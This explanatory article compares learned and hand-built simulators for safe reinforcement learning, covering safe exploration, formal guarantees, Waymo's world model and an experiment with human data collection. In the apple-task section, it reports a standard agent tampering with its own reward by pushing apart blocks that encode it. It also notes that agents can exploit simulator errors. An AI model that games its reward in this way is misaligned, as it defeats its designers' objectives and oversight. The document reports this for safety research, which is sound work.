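# Learned simulators versus hand-built simulators for safer reinforcement learning

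## Why learning by trial and error calls for a simulator

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the result. The agent starts with no information about what its actions do, so it makes mistakes as it learns. Where those mistakes could injure someone or wreck equipment, engineers usually train the agent in a simulator first. They can build the simulator by hand, writing the environment's rules and physics into a program, or they can train a neural network on recordings of the real environment to predict what each action leads to. Researchers have proposed learned simulators mainly for tasks that have no hand-built one, and have combined them with human feedback where people can recognise danger but cannot easily define it.

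### A robot on a platform

A wheeled robot, for example, might have to cross a raised platform with no railing to reach a charger on the far side. The *state* is the full description of the situation at one moment, which here means the robot's position, direction and speed. (A real robot usually gets only a partial view of the state, such as a camera picture, called an *observation*.) An *action* is what the robot does next, such as applying force to its wheels. After each action, the robot enters a new state and software issues a *reward*, perhaps +1 for reaching the charger, −10 for going over the edge and 0 otherwise. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. A *trajectory* is the record of a run as a sequence of states and actions: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on.

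Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows why this robot has to fall. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, γ discounts later rewards, and α scales each correction. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the robot stands at the edge. "Forward" and "back" both have the value 0, so the estimates don't favor either action. The designers programmed a reward of −10 for a fall, but the robot receives that number only after it falls. A fall ends the run, so the term for future rewards drops out, and with α = 0.1 the estimate for "forward" goes from 0 to −1. A second fall from the same spot takes it to −1.9 and a third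 to −2.71.

One fall is enough to make "forward" look worse than "back" at that spot, but the robot still has to learn about the rest of the edge, at other angles and speeds. A neural network, used in place of a table of estimates, applies each lesson to similar states, which prevents some falls but not the first. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point for *model-free* agents, which learn straight from experience without predicting consequences. Without prior knowledge, such an agent avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one.

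The agent also has to explore, because it would never find a better route if it only repeated what it had already tried. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that common exploration rules make no attempt to avoid danger. One rule picks a random action some fraction of the time. Another treats untried actions as promising, so the robot would favor an edge it hasn't tested. They thought that more sophisticated strategies could be even worse, because consistently following a bad plan may do more damage than acting at random.

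An agent can make many mistakes while it learns by trial and error. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that a standard model-free agent in a simulated arena with open sides fell more than 900 times, in its best case, before it learned not to. Saunders and colleagues counted over ten thousand catastrophes in each of three Atari games when nobody intervened. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because in one of the games, Pong, the "catastrophe" was entering a zone of the screen that the ordinary score gave the agent no reason to avoid. Stronger evidence comes from their comparison agent, which received a large penalty for every catastrophe but whose catastrophe rate still appeared to settle above zero. In Pong, they traced this to the network forgetting the lesson as the agent went without catastrophes, so the agent had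 to cause more of them to learn it again.

### Safe exploration

*Safe exploration* means learning a task without entering unsafe states along the way. An unsafe state is any situation the agent must not enter, such as a fall or a collision. Much of the research tries only to keep the time in unsafe states low. Saunders and colleagues were stricter and treated certain actions as unacceptable from the first minute of training, just as a learner driver may go slowly but may not hit a pedestrian. In *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, Leike and Reddy (2019) described what they considered the hardest version of the problem. The agent starts without knowing how the environment works or which states are unsafe, and it can learn about the unsafe states only from a person's feedback.

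*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) points out that even when an objective correctly penalises every unacceptable side effect, so that a fully trained agent would avoid them all, an agent still in training goes on causing them. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) identifies a theoretical limit for agents guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in any environment. The guarantee requires an agent to keep exploring, and if destruction always stays within reach, exploring eventually destroys or incapacitates it. The paper presents this as a negative result for the whole field, and the result suggests that knowledge of the danger has to come from a source other than the agent's own trials.

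Designers can supply some of this knowledge as fixed rules. For example, a robot helicopter can be programmed to climb whenever it gets too near the ground. Amodei and colleagues judged that this works when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance, but that it is unlikely to work for an agent running a power grid. A person can also supply the knowledge by watching the agent and blocking dangerous moves. Saunders and colleagues had someone do this for four and a half hours, then trained a classifier to imitate the blocking. No catastrophes occurred in two of the games. In the third, Road Runner, which had more varied dangers, deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001. The researchers estimated that some other Atari games would need years of a person's time.

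Researchers in 2026 are still looking for safer ways for agents to learn by trial and error. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) restricts the agent's learning to a set of states that meet predefined safety constraints, but allows a small chance of leaving that set. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Vignola, Lee and colleagues have the agent keep several candidate models of how the world responds and accept only behaviour that meets the safety constraints in all of them. They still call safe exploration a fundamental challenge that limits the use of reinforcement learning in the real world.

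### Prediction and judgment

A simulator takes a state and an action and returns the state that follows. Feeding each result back in with the next action produces a *rollout*, a simulated trajectory. The platform robot can then fall 900 times overnight for only the cost of electricity. Amodei and colleagues recommended doing as much exploration as possible in simulation, though they expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. Saunders and colleagues were more doubtful about simulating tasks that involve people, because safety matters most in those tasks and people change their behaviour in response to a machine in ways that are hard to simulate.

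Even a perfect simulator only predicts what happens. Safe training also requires a definition of which outcomes are unacceptable, and the laws of motion don't provide one. They don't make the floor below the platform a worse place for the robot than the platform itself. If the charger stood on that floor and the reward counted only arrival time, training in an accurate simulator would help the robot learn to go over the edge, because that is the quickest route to the charger.

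*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that separates prediction from judgment, though on a toy problem and with a program standing in for the human judge. An agent had to cross a square map to a goal while avoiding a trap. It predicted its next position with a formula the researchers wrote, which added the velocity and a little noise to the current position. The formula did not include the trap. The agent learned about the trap only through a *reward model*, a network trained on judgments of which situations are good, neutral or unsafe. When the judgments came from ordinary runs, which started far from the trap and rarely met it, the reward model did not learn about the trap, and the finished agent failed 75% of the time from a new starting point. With the same prediction formula but judgments that covered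 imagined positions all over the map, the agent never entered the trap.

Judgment without prediction also fails. A robot may be able to tell from a photograph that lying at the foot of the platform is bad, but if it can't predict that its next push will put it there, it has to push to find out.

Safe training has usually required both a simulator and a procedure that detects unsafe behaviour, and Rahtz and colleagues observed that many real tasks have neither. For the platform, the procedure is one line of code that checks the robot's height. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a robot is alarming a person who is carrying a tray. Rahtz and colleagues therefore required only that a person watching a trajectory can recognise when it contains an unsafe state or is heading for one.

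### Hand-built and learned simulators

In a *hand-built simulator*, people write the environment's rules, physics and objects. For the platform, a programmer would enter the robot's mass, the friction of its wheels and the shape of the floor, and the program would calculate the motion a few milliseconds at a time. A *learned simulator* is a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict what follows from an action. Each recorded step contains a state, an action and the next state, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its predictions come close to the records. Nobody programs in rules about gravity or edges, so the network's predictions about them depend on the recordings used to train it.

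Learned simulators have several names, including dynamics model, neural environment simulator and world model. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as an internal model that predicts how an environment changes and how those changes depend on the agent's actions. People outside reinforcement learning use the term more loosely. World Labs complains in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) that it now covers video generators, physics engines and language models improvising a game.

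Neural networks are also *differentiable*, which matters for safety work because it means that one can compute how a small change in each input changes the output. Suppose the robot keeps nine tenths of its speed from one step to the next, adds whatever push it receives, and then moves by its new speed. Over three steps, one extra unit of push at the first step carries it 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 units further. The same push adds 1.9 units at the second step and only 1 at the third. These three numbers are the *gradient* of the final position with respect to the pushes. Someone looking for ways the simulated robot might go over the edge can increase the pushes in those proportions and repeat.

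For a neural network, the calculation runs backward from the end of the rollout, multiplying the effect of each step on the next. With a hundred steps and two controls, testing each input's effect on the score separately would take two hundred additional rollouts, whereas one backward pass computes all two hundred effects. Both the motion and the final score must be differentiable, which *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) names as the main restriction on the technique. A reward model's score is differentiable because the model is a neural network.

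Some hand-built simulators provide gradients, but many do not, so a project may use both a hand-built simulator and a learned one. *SuperMimic* (2026), a system for controlling humanoid robots, trains a network to imitate a hand-built physics simulator whose equations are known, so that it can differentiate through the network.

### From game simulators to safety research

World Labs traces the idea of learning with an internal model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote about neural versions in 1990, in *Making the World Differentiable*, but convincing results on images took much longer. In *Recurrent Environment Simulators*, Chiappa, Racaniere and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) trained networks that predicted coherently hundreds of steps ahead in ten Atari games, a car-racing game and 3D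 mazes. They found that networks predicted better over long stretches when trained with their own earlier predictions as input instead of the true frames, though their short-term predictions were somewhat less sharp.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, then trained an agent entirely inside such a network. They recorded 10,000 runs of random play in a game where monsters throw fireballs, and taught the network to predict the next frame and whether the player dies in it. The agent used the predicted deaths as its learning signal. In the real game, it survived about 1,100 time steps on average, above the pass mark of 750. The same experiments also showed the main hazard of the approach, which is that an agent can do well in the model and fail in the real game. With the network's randomness set near zero, its monsters never fired, and agents trained there scored 2,086 out of 2,100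 inside the model but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play.

This earlier work was not safety research, and the players who generated the recordings were free to die in the game. In 2019, Reddy and colleagues, from Berkeley and DeepMind, applied learned simulators to safety with ReQueST, a method that asks people to judge behaviour simulated by a model. Its recordings still came from random exploration. The researchers acknowledged that this could pass through unsafe states, but argued that one model could serve many later tasks, so the exploration would not have to be repeated for each one. In 2022, Rahtz and colleagues replaced the random exploration with people moving carefully through a 3D world, and used real people as judges instead of the stand-in from the 2019 experiments.

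People first record themselves driving the robot around the platform, close to the edge but not over it, and engineers train a network on the recordings until it can simulate the platform. An optimiser searches this model for action sequences worth showing to people, including some that seem to end badly. People judge clips of these imagined sequences, the engineers train a reward model on their judgments, and the search usually runs again with the improved reward model. The engineers then train a policy inside the model, or have the robot use the model to plan as it goes. Before deploying the robot on the real platform, they check the model's predictions against recordings it has not seen and look for behaviour that succeeds only because the model is wrong.

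## Deciding whether to build a simulator or learn one

Engineers would probably not need a learned simulator for the platform robot. Rigid wheels on a flat floor follow a few short equations, which a programmer could write down faster than anyone could record enough driving data. The choice gets harder if the robot also has to carry a tray past people and spread a tablecloth. The programmer would then need rules for how cloth and people move, and recording data might be less work than writing those rules.

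### The case for learning

Many real tasks have no simulator, so the choice is often between recording data and programming a simulator from scratch. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes what programming one involves for a robot that works from camera images. To test whether the robot will close a laptop that has scissors lying on it, someone must first create a digital laptop and digital scissors, and every new test needs new objects. The objects must also behave realistically, and people and objects that bend are hard to simulate. Finally, the simulated images must resemble those from the robot's cameras, which can take experts months of repeated adjustment.

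*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports the last point with a test in which a robot arm moved in the real world while its policy received simulated pictures. The pictures accounted for most of the mismatch between simulated and real results, even though a person might not have noticed the differences in lighting and shadow.

The Gemini Robotics Team fine-tuned Veo 2, a video generator, on robot recordings instead of modelling objects one by one. Given a starting image and a sequence of robot poses, the fine-tuned model could generate what four cameras would show. The team added hazards by editing the starting image. In a scene with scissors and an open laptop, the robot's policy closed the laptop without moving the scissors, both in simulation and with real props.

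The same method works for different machines. Engineers start with a generator already trained on a huge range of video, add an input for actions, and train it further on recordings of their own machine. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did this for another type of robot arm with a small open model, and Waymo has done something similar for cars. Hand-built simulators for driving and towel-folding might share a physics engine, but engineers would have to build nearly everything else separately for each.

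New recordings can also correct a learned simulator's errors without anyone rewriting it, but the evidence for this is weaker. The Gemini Robotics Team expects more varied recordings to fix the physical mistakes it saw, but did not test that. More data also helps only in the situations it covers, and careful people avoid accidents while recording. An advantage that depends less on what the recordings cover is that neural networks provide gradients, which many hand-built simulators do not.

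### The case for building

The rule given earlier for the platform robot's motion, new speed = 0.9 × old speed + push, is short enough to check. If the simulated robot rolls too far, an engineer can measure how quickly the real wheels slow down and change 0.9 to 0.85. A network trained on the same robot spreads that information over thousands or millions of internal numbers, none of which represents friction on its own.

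The rule also gives a sensible answer for pushes outside the recorded range. If the recordings contain only pushes between 0 and 1, the rule still adds 3 to the speed when the push is 3. The network was never trained on a push that large, so it might predict almost anything. The rule may also be wrong for large pushes, because real wheels slip when the motor pushes too hard, but an engineer can see that the rule leaves out slipping and add it.

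A physics engine also applies conservation laws in situations nobody has recorded. An object stays in the scene until the code removes it, and colliding blocks conserve momentum apart from small numerical errors. A video generator has no such rules. In one of the Gemini Robotics Team's simulations, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling a different one. Wang, Chou and colleagues, in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, warn users of their online demonstration that the cloth will look strange if they move the robot's arms to positions not covered by the training data.

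Errors are also easier to trace in a hand-built simulator, because an engineer can print the position of every object and the force of every contact. Jeon and colleagues describe a failure in generated video where a policy picks up the correct object, the object vanishes because of a simulator error, and a pass-or-fail score counts the run against the policy. They reduced the problem by using a vision-language model, which can interpret pictures and text, to give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 5 and check the wrist-camera view for simulator errors. This raised the rank correlation with real-world results from 0.922 to 0.970, where 1 means that the simulator ranks the policies in the same order as the real-world results.

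They also found a subtler fault in a small test with a robot that pushes objects. Some methods that train a network on its own predictions, as Chiappa and colleagues did, produced plausible videos in which the simulated objects followed the robot's actions less accurately. During this training, the network's predicted scene drifts slightly from the real one, but the recording it is trained to match still shows what each action did from the real position. For safety work this is worse than a blurry picture, because the purpose is to learn what an action leads to.

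Hand-built simulators also have the advantage of exact repetition. They can start a hundred runs with the cup in the same place, then move the cup one centimetre and change nothing else. A learned simulator can repeat a run if its random numbers stay the same, but a small edit to the starting image may change other things in the video too.

The choice is least clear for tasks that involve a lot of contact. A physics engine applies the same contact rule every time, and the Gemini Robotics Team accepts that this structure may help with such tasks. But the rule needs values for friction, stiffness and mass, and people often guess them. Jain and colleagues used their physics engine's default contact settings and let users estimate the objects' masses. It is useful that readers can see those values, but they may still be wrong.

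### Does a safety guarantee need a readable model?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make a more ambitious argument for models that people can inspect. They think AI systems in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that testing alone cannot show that a system meets them. For example, if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only under the same conditions. If other drivers get used to the cars and drive more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold.

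They propose to replace or supplement such estimates with a proof of safety, or a proven limit on the probability of harm. This requires a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes, and a verifier, which checks the AI system against it. It also requires a world model, their term for any mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, including one written by hand. The specification concerns outcomes such as injuries, but the system produces only outputs such as motor commands, so the verifier needs the model to work out which outcomes those outputs would lead to. A mistake in the model can therefore make the proof worthless, and people can catch mistakes more easily in a model they can read.

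The paper ranks world models on six levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no model, and level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, like most learned simulators in this field. Level 2 is a network that generates cause-and-effect models, and people test whether the network gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. Level 3 uses cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited, though a machine may have helped write them. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a valid simplification of physical law. Level 5 uses no model and instead requires the specification to hold in every possible world.

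Dalrymple and colleagues place manually written models on level 4 or 5. That seems high for everyday simulators, because a physics engine with default friction settings comes with no proof that it simplifies physical law correctly. They also accept that people may be unable to write accurate enough models of human users or the world economy by hand, and suggest that language models could write them as readable programs. Their argument therefore supports using simulators that people can read, whether a person or a language model wrote them.

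One objection is that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. By their formula, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier proves a policy safe in the model for n steps, the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The model must still be very accurate, because the guarantee weakens with every step. With an error chance of 0.1% per step, the guarantee is about 90% after 100 steps but only about 37% after 1,000, which a robot acting 50 times a second reaches in 20 seconds.

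Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs apply only to models, not to the world. Engineers on the Perseverance Mars mission proved certain properties of the lander's software, but the proof did not cover the landing. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues similarly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spend the effort listing possible dangers and asking why each would or would not occur.

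*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be true without being exact. Suppose a robot shares a room with people who never move faster than 2 metres per second. Nobody can predict where a person will walk, but in the next half second they will stay within 1 metre of where they are now. A robot that can stop in half a second and keeps more than 1 metre away will not run into anyone, wherever they walk. The post's own example is a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that trained entirely in a simulator fitted to data. The engineers approximated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. That approximation has no proven error limit, so the post recommends a monitor that compares predictions with reality during use and switches to a backup controller when they diverge.

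Loose limits become useless if they widen too fast. After ten seconds, the person in the example could be anywhere within 20 metres, so a robot planning that far ahead could prove its plan safe only if it stayed out of the building. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would write such a limit for human psychology, which matters if the danger is an AI that manipulates people. Psychology has no obvious equivalent of a top walking speed. The defence is convincing for short-term physical hazards, but much less so for systems whose effects depend on what people think.

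Dickson also doubted that AI would speed up formal modelling before it was too late. Frontier models then improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. He directed a research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency, and explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had dropped a plan to fund specialised AI for this work because he expected general models to gain many of the abilities anyway. The programme also broadened from physical control systems to software, partly because results come faster there. Nora Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 the programme's initial focus was cybersecurity. She expects AI to do more of the proving while people audit the specifications and assumptions. For a physical robot, one of those assumptions is that the model matches the world, so faster proving does not answer the critics' main objection.

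Work on readable models of the physical world is still at an early stage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and describes them as still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which an agent learns a predictive model and also builds a simpler symbolic version for a verifier to check. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, adds that accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe, because errors can also enter through its sensors, memory, scoring of outcomes or later updates. An audit of only the motion rules would miss these errors.

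### The Waymo World Model

The most prominent industrial simulator is learned, and it is used in a business where mistakes can kill people. In February 2026 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, announced the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated driving scenes. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 had learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce readings from its cars' laser distance sensors (lidar) as well as camera images.

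Waymo says that most simulation models in its industry learn only from each company's own driving. Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, but would have encountered few tornadoes and presumably few elephants. Its announcement shows simulations of both, along with a flooded cul-de-sac and a truck facing the wrong way across the road.

Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

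- Driving actions: they can change what the car does and see what follows, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way.
- Scene layout: they can rearrange roads and traffic signals and decide where other road users are and how they behave.
- Language: they can type a description to change the weather or the time of day, or to generate a whole scene.

The first of these explains why Waymo prefers a fully learned model to scene reconstruction. A common reconstruction method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a place as many soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded pictures. It works well near the recorded route, but the picture breaks down if the simulated car turns down a side street that the cameras never recorded. The Waymo World Model fills in the missing street with something plausible. This is helpful for testing how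 the car reacts to a street, but the generated street may differ from the real one, for example by having a parked van where the real one has a crossing.

Waymo's announcement describes the results as highly realistic but gives no measurements of realism. Waymo doesn't report how often the car behaves the same way in a simulated scene and its real counterpart, how far simulated lidar distances are from real ones, or whether the model has made the cars any safer. For ordinary streets, it could check these things against its recordings. It has far less to check a simulated tornado against, since by its own account such events are almost impossible to record at scale. A bad reaction to a simulated elephant would give engineers something to investigate, but a good reaction would be only weak evidence that the car would react well to a real one.

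### Hybrid simulators

Many projects hand-build the parts of a simulator they understand and learn the rest. In PolaRiS, a person films a room for two to five minutes and films the robot separately. Software fits a variant of Gaussian splats to each video and extracts solid surfaces from them. A physics engine uses the surfaces to calculate collisions, while the splats provide the images. A separate network turns a few photographs of an object into a 3D copy that the robot can pick up. Setting up a new scene usually takes under 20 minutes of a person's time and less than an hour in total, so the method removes much of the modelling work that the Gemini Robotics Team complained about.

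Jain and colleagues still had to train the policies a little more on about 350 demonstrations from other simulated rooms, because without this training, scores in the simulator were too unreliable to rank the policies. They also used only rigid objects in their scenes, and they say that soft materials and complex contact remain hard for current simulators.

*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) addresses some of those cases by fitting both the physics and the visuals to data. Its tasks include packing a soft toy and routing a rope. In one toy-packing test, the policy succeeded most often after 5,000 rounds of training and did much worse by 7,000, both in the simulator and on the real robot. Someone using the simulator would therefore have known to stop training early. The success rates themselves did not always match, and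 each is based on only 16 to 27 attempts.

A different kind of hybrid keeps the physics engine and adds a learned correction:

next state = physics engine's prediction + learned correction

If the engine predicts that a push will slide a box 20 centimetres, but the box slides 18 in recordings, the network learns to subtract 2. This network has less to learn than one that must predict the whole motion. Its correction may be badly wrong in situations very different from the recorded ones, but engineers can limit the correction's size and fall back on the engine. The table-tennis simulator does something similar, using springs instead of a network to model what the basic physics got wrong.

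Wang and colleagues divide the work the other way round. Their network predicts the difficult part, how cloth and other objects move inside a marked workspace. The room comes from a scan, and the robot's arms come from an ordinary geometric model. They show videos of real robots folding cloth and inserting a plug with policies trained only on simulator data, but give no success rates for these tasks.

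Companies have begun to join these methods into a loop called *real-to-sim-to-real*. Engineers record a real task, reconstruct it as a simulation and generate thousands of variations in lighting, clutter, friction and camera position. They train a policy on the variations, then test it on the real robot. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) reports that policies trained this way learned complex manipulation tasks with no real-world training data and ran for hours on physical robots. A week earlier, World Labs had bought the firm behind the system, so these are a seller's claims about its own product.

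### The same policies in both kinds of simulator

Jain and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They measured how well four robot policies did in six real scenes, then checked which simulator best predicted the results. In Libero, a widely used hand-built simulator, nearly all the policies succeeded 90 to 95% of the time, although in reality they ranged from poor to good. Libero's scores therefore gave almost no basis for choosing between them. The policies had already had extra training on Libero's tasks, and that training used about ten times as much computing as the PolaRiS tests.

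The learned simulator, Ctrl-World, often generated impossible events when the robot touched something, so it ranked policies in the wrong order. Its *mean maximum rank violation* was 0.22. For each policy, this score takes the largest real-world gap between it and any policy the simulator wrongly placed above or below it, then averages those gaps. A perfect ranking gives 0, and reversing two policies that really score 0.8 and 0.5 gives 0.3.

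PolaRiS, the hybrid, did best. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.9 with the real ones (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), and the lowest correlation among the six scenes was 0.81. Four points can line up by luck, though this is less likely across six scenes. Jain and colleagues were also comparing their own system with other people's.

The verdict that learned simulators rank policies unreliably was soon out of date. Seven months later, Jeon and colleagues tested eight policies in a learned simulator, starting from the first camera images of real trials in RoboArena, a large real-world robot benchmark. Over 4,186 simulated runs, the policies' scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard. PolaRiS had reached 0.98 against the same benchmark, but in a different test, so the two figures don't show that the learned simulator is better. Jeon and colleagues'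 result does show that learned simulators can rank policies reliably, and that the earlier problem was specific to Ctrl-World and similar models.

Jeon and colleagues then edited the starting images to look like places such as a nuclear facility and a spacecraft, and still found a correlation of 0.970. They take this as a sign that the simulator could support safe testing before robots go to such places. But they compared the new scores with the same leaderboard, which comes from ordinary settings, so the result shows that changing the scenery hardly altered the ranking. Nobody ran the robots in a nuclear facility to check the ranking there.

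Other researchers use a hand-built simulator as the reference and measure how closely a learned one matches it. *RoboScape* (2025) describes a test with versions of one object-lifting policy, saved at different points in its training. The researchers ran each version 100 times in the hand-built simulator and 100 times in each of three learned ones. Success rates in their own model correlated at 0.953 with those in the hand-built simulator, while the correlations for the two rival models were much lower. *WorldGym* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison, after checking the learned simulator's predictions against both a hand-built simulator and videos of real robots. Comparing success rates between two simulators is safe and inexpensive, but a learned simulator can score perfectly by copying the hand-built simulator's mistakes.

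All of these comparisons test policies that have already been trained. None of them counts the real-world accidents of two policies that differ only in whether they were trained in a hand-built or a learned simulator. Training is also a harder test of a simulator, because a policy that improves inside it for millions of steps has many chances to find and exploit the simulator's errors. The high correlations are therefore good evidence for using learned simulators to compare policies, but weaker evidence for using them to train safe ones.

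### Matching the simulator to the task

Most real tasks have several of the properties below, and often some favor building a simulator while others favor learning one. For example, a delivery robot's wheels are understood well enough to model by hand, but the people around it are harder to model, so a hybrid is worth considering.

| Property of the task | Choice it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
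| Known physics, with rigid parts and few objects | Hand-built | The rules are short, and they still apply in situations that nobody recorded. |
| Cloth, liquids or other soft materials | Learned, or a hybrid with fitted physics | Hand-written rules are hard to get right, and recordings are often easier to obtain. |
| Rare hazards | Hand-built if people can write the rules of the hazard; otherwise a learned simulator with broad video training | A programmer can place a known hazard exactly. A video-trained model can suggest hazards nobody thought of, but its version of them needs checking. |
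| People present | Learned for realistic behaviour; hand-built limits for short-term physical safety | Nobody can write accurate rules for what people will do, but a limit such as top walking speed can be enough to prevent a collision. |
| Need for audit | Hand-built, or a hybrid with readable motion rules | Inspectors can check the rules and trace errors, though they still have to compare the model with reality. |
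| Plenty of varied data available | Learned | One training recipe can replace a large modelling project. |
| Little data available | Hand-built, or a physics engine with a small learned correction | Written rules supply what the recordings lack. |

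## Gathering data safely and training the simulator

A learned simulator needs recordings of the real environment, and people have to make them without causing the accidents the simulator is supposed to prevent. Rahtz and colleagues tried this in a 3D game world, where accidents hurt nobody and the researchers could count them.

### The apple task and its two hazards

The agent's task is to eat three apples in an arena by moving close to them. Two apples lie in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent sees a first-person image of 96 by 72 pixels and chooses how far to move forward or back and how sharply to turn. A run ends when the agent eats the apple behind the gate or after 900 steps (about 15 seconds).

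In one version of the task, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge, like the platform robot. In the other, the agent can change its own reward by bumping into either of two red blocks, because the distance between them encodes the reward. The blocks are about 1 metre apart for a reward of 0, and the environment moves one of them r metres further away to give a reward of r. If the agent hits the block that the environment moves, the environment corrects the block's position at the next step, but if the agent hits the other block, every reward is wrong until the run ends. The agent must not touch either block, but a standard agent learned to push them apart and collect the false reward.

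Each version came in three sizes. The apples stayed the same distance from the agent's starting point in all three, so a larger arena left more room between the agent's route and the danger.

### Recording the arena

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total, eight hours each, recording about 15,000 trajectories (roughly 10 million frames). They were told that their main aim was to explore and that eating apples was secondary. They were to visit the gate, the middle and the edges, look at objects from many angles, and sometimes leave the apples alone. They also had to be as careful as possible not to fall or touch a block.

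Recordings of skilled play would have covered only a few efficient routes. An agent that plans inside the simulator also considers inefficient routes and needs correct predictions for those too. The method therefore takes more data than imitation learning, in which an agent copies good demonstrations and doesn't have to learn about the rest of the arena.

The contractors steered with a keyboard, where a key is either pressed or not, but the agent can choose any strength of movement, so the software varied the size of each movement at random. This made the controls jerky, but it gave the network examples of the effects of both small and large movements. That variety also matters when an optimiser later searches the simulator, because the optimiser may adjust an action to any value in the range.

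The work was dull, and some contractors did nothing or moved in a straight line. To catch this, the researchers watched grids of videos at high speed. They also counted how many steps of each run contained no action, how often the action changed and how many different actions occurred. To check *coverage*, the share of relevant situations that the data contains, they used the game's record of rewards, which showed how often someone had eaten an apple. Real tasks, such as those in a kitchen, have no such record, so the researchers suggest training classifiers to recognise the important situations and count them.

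The contractors still had some accidents, which were the only unsafe events during training because the agent never practised in the real arena. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent these accidents and thought that giving contractors incentives to be careful would bring the number close to zero.

It is hard to say how much data a real task such as loading a dishwasher would need. Dividing the data collection among 20 people also requires that all of them can do the task safely. Few people can fly a helicopter, and recordings of cautious flight would not show how the aircraft behaves during aerobatics, so expert pilots would have to perform the manoeuvres.

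### How the simulator works

The simulator consists of three networks. The *encoder* (E) turns all the pictures so far into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that summarises the situation. It needs a memory because an apple behind the agent is missing from the current picture but may have appeared in an earlier one. The *next-state network* (M) takes a latent state and an action and computes the following latent state. The *decoder* (F) turns a latent state back into a picture. With o for a real picture, ô for a predicted one, l for a latent state and a for an action, a rollout works like this:

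l₀ = E(o₁, …, oₜ)

l₁ = M(l₀, a₁), l₂ = M(l₁, a₂), and so on

ôₜ₊₁ = F(l₁), ôₜ₊₂ = F(l₂), and so on

After the first line, the simulator receives no real pictures, so its predictions depend only on the latent state and the chosen actions. This makes the starting pictures important. In the version with red blocks, the researchers had to start the agent where it could see the blocks, because otherwise the simulator put them in arbitrary places. Real hazards, however, are often out of view at the start.

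Training penalises the squared difference between predicted and recorded frames, pixel by pixel. If it compared only the next frame, the network could achieve a small error by repeating the last one, without learning what actions do, because neighbouring frames are almost identical at 60 frames a second. Over 150 frames, or two and a half seconds, the agent may turn right round, so repeating the last frame no longer works. The training procedure therefore picks six starting points in each recording and runs the next-state network 150 steps ahead from each, using the recorded actions. To save memory, it decodes only ten of those steps, chosen at random, and compares them with the real frames.

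The simulator has 50 million adjustable numbers. More than half of them are in the decoder, and only 4 million are in the next-state network, which learns the effects of actions. Rahtz and colleagues trained six simulators, one for each version and size of the arena, and each took about two weeks on eight graphics processors.

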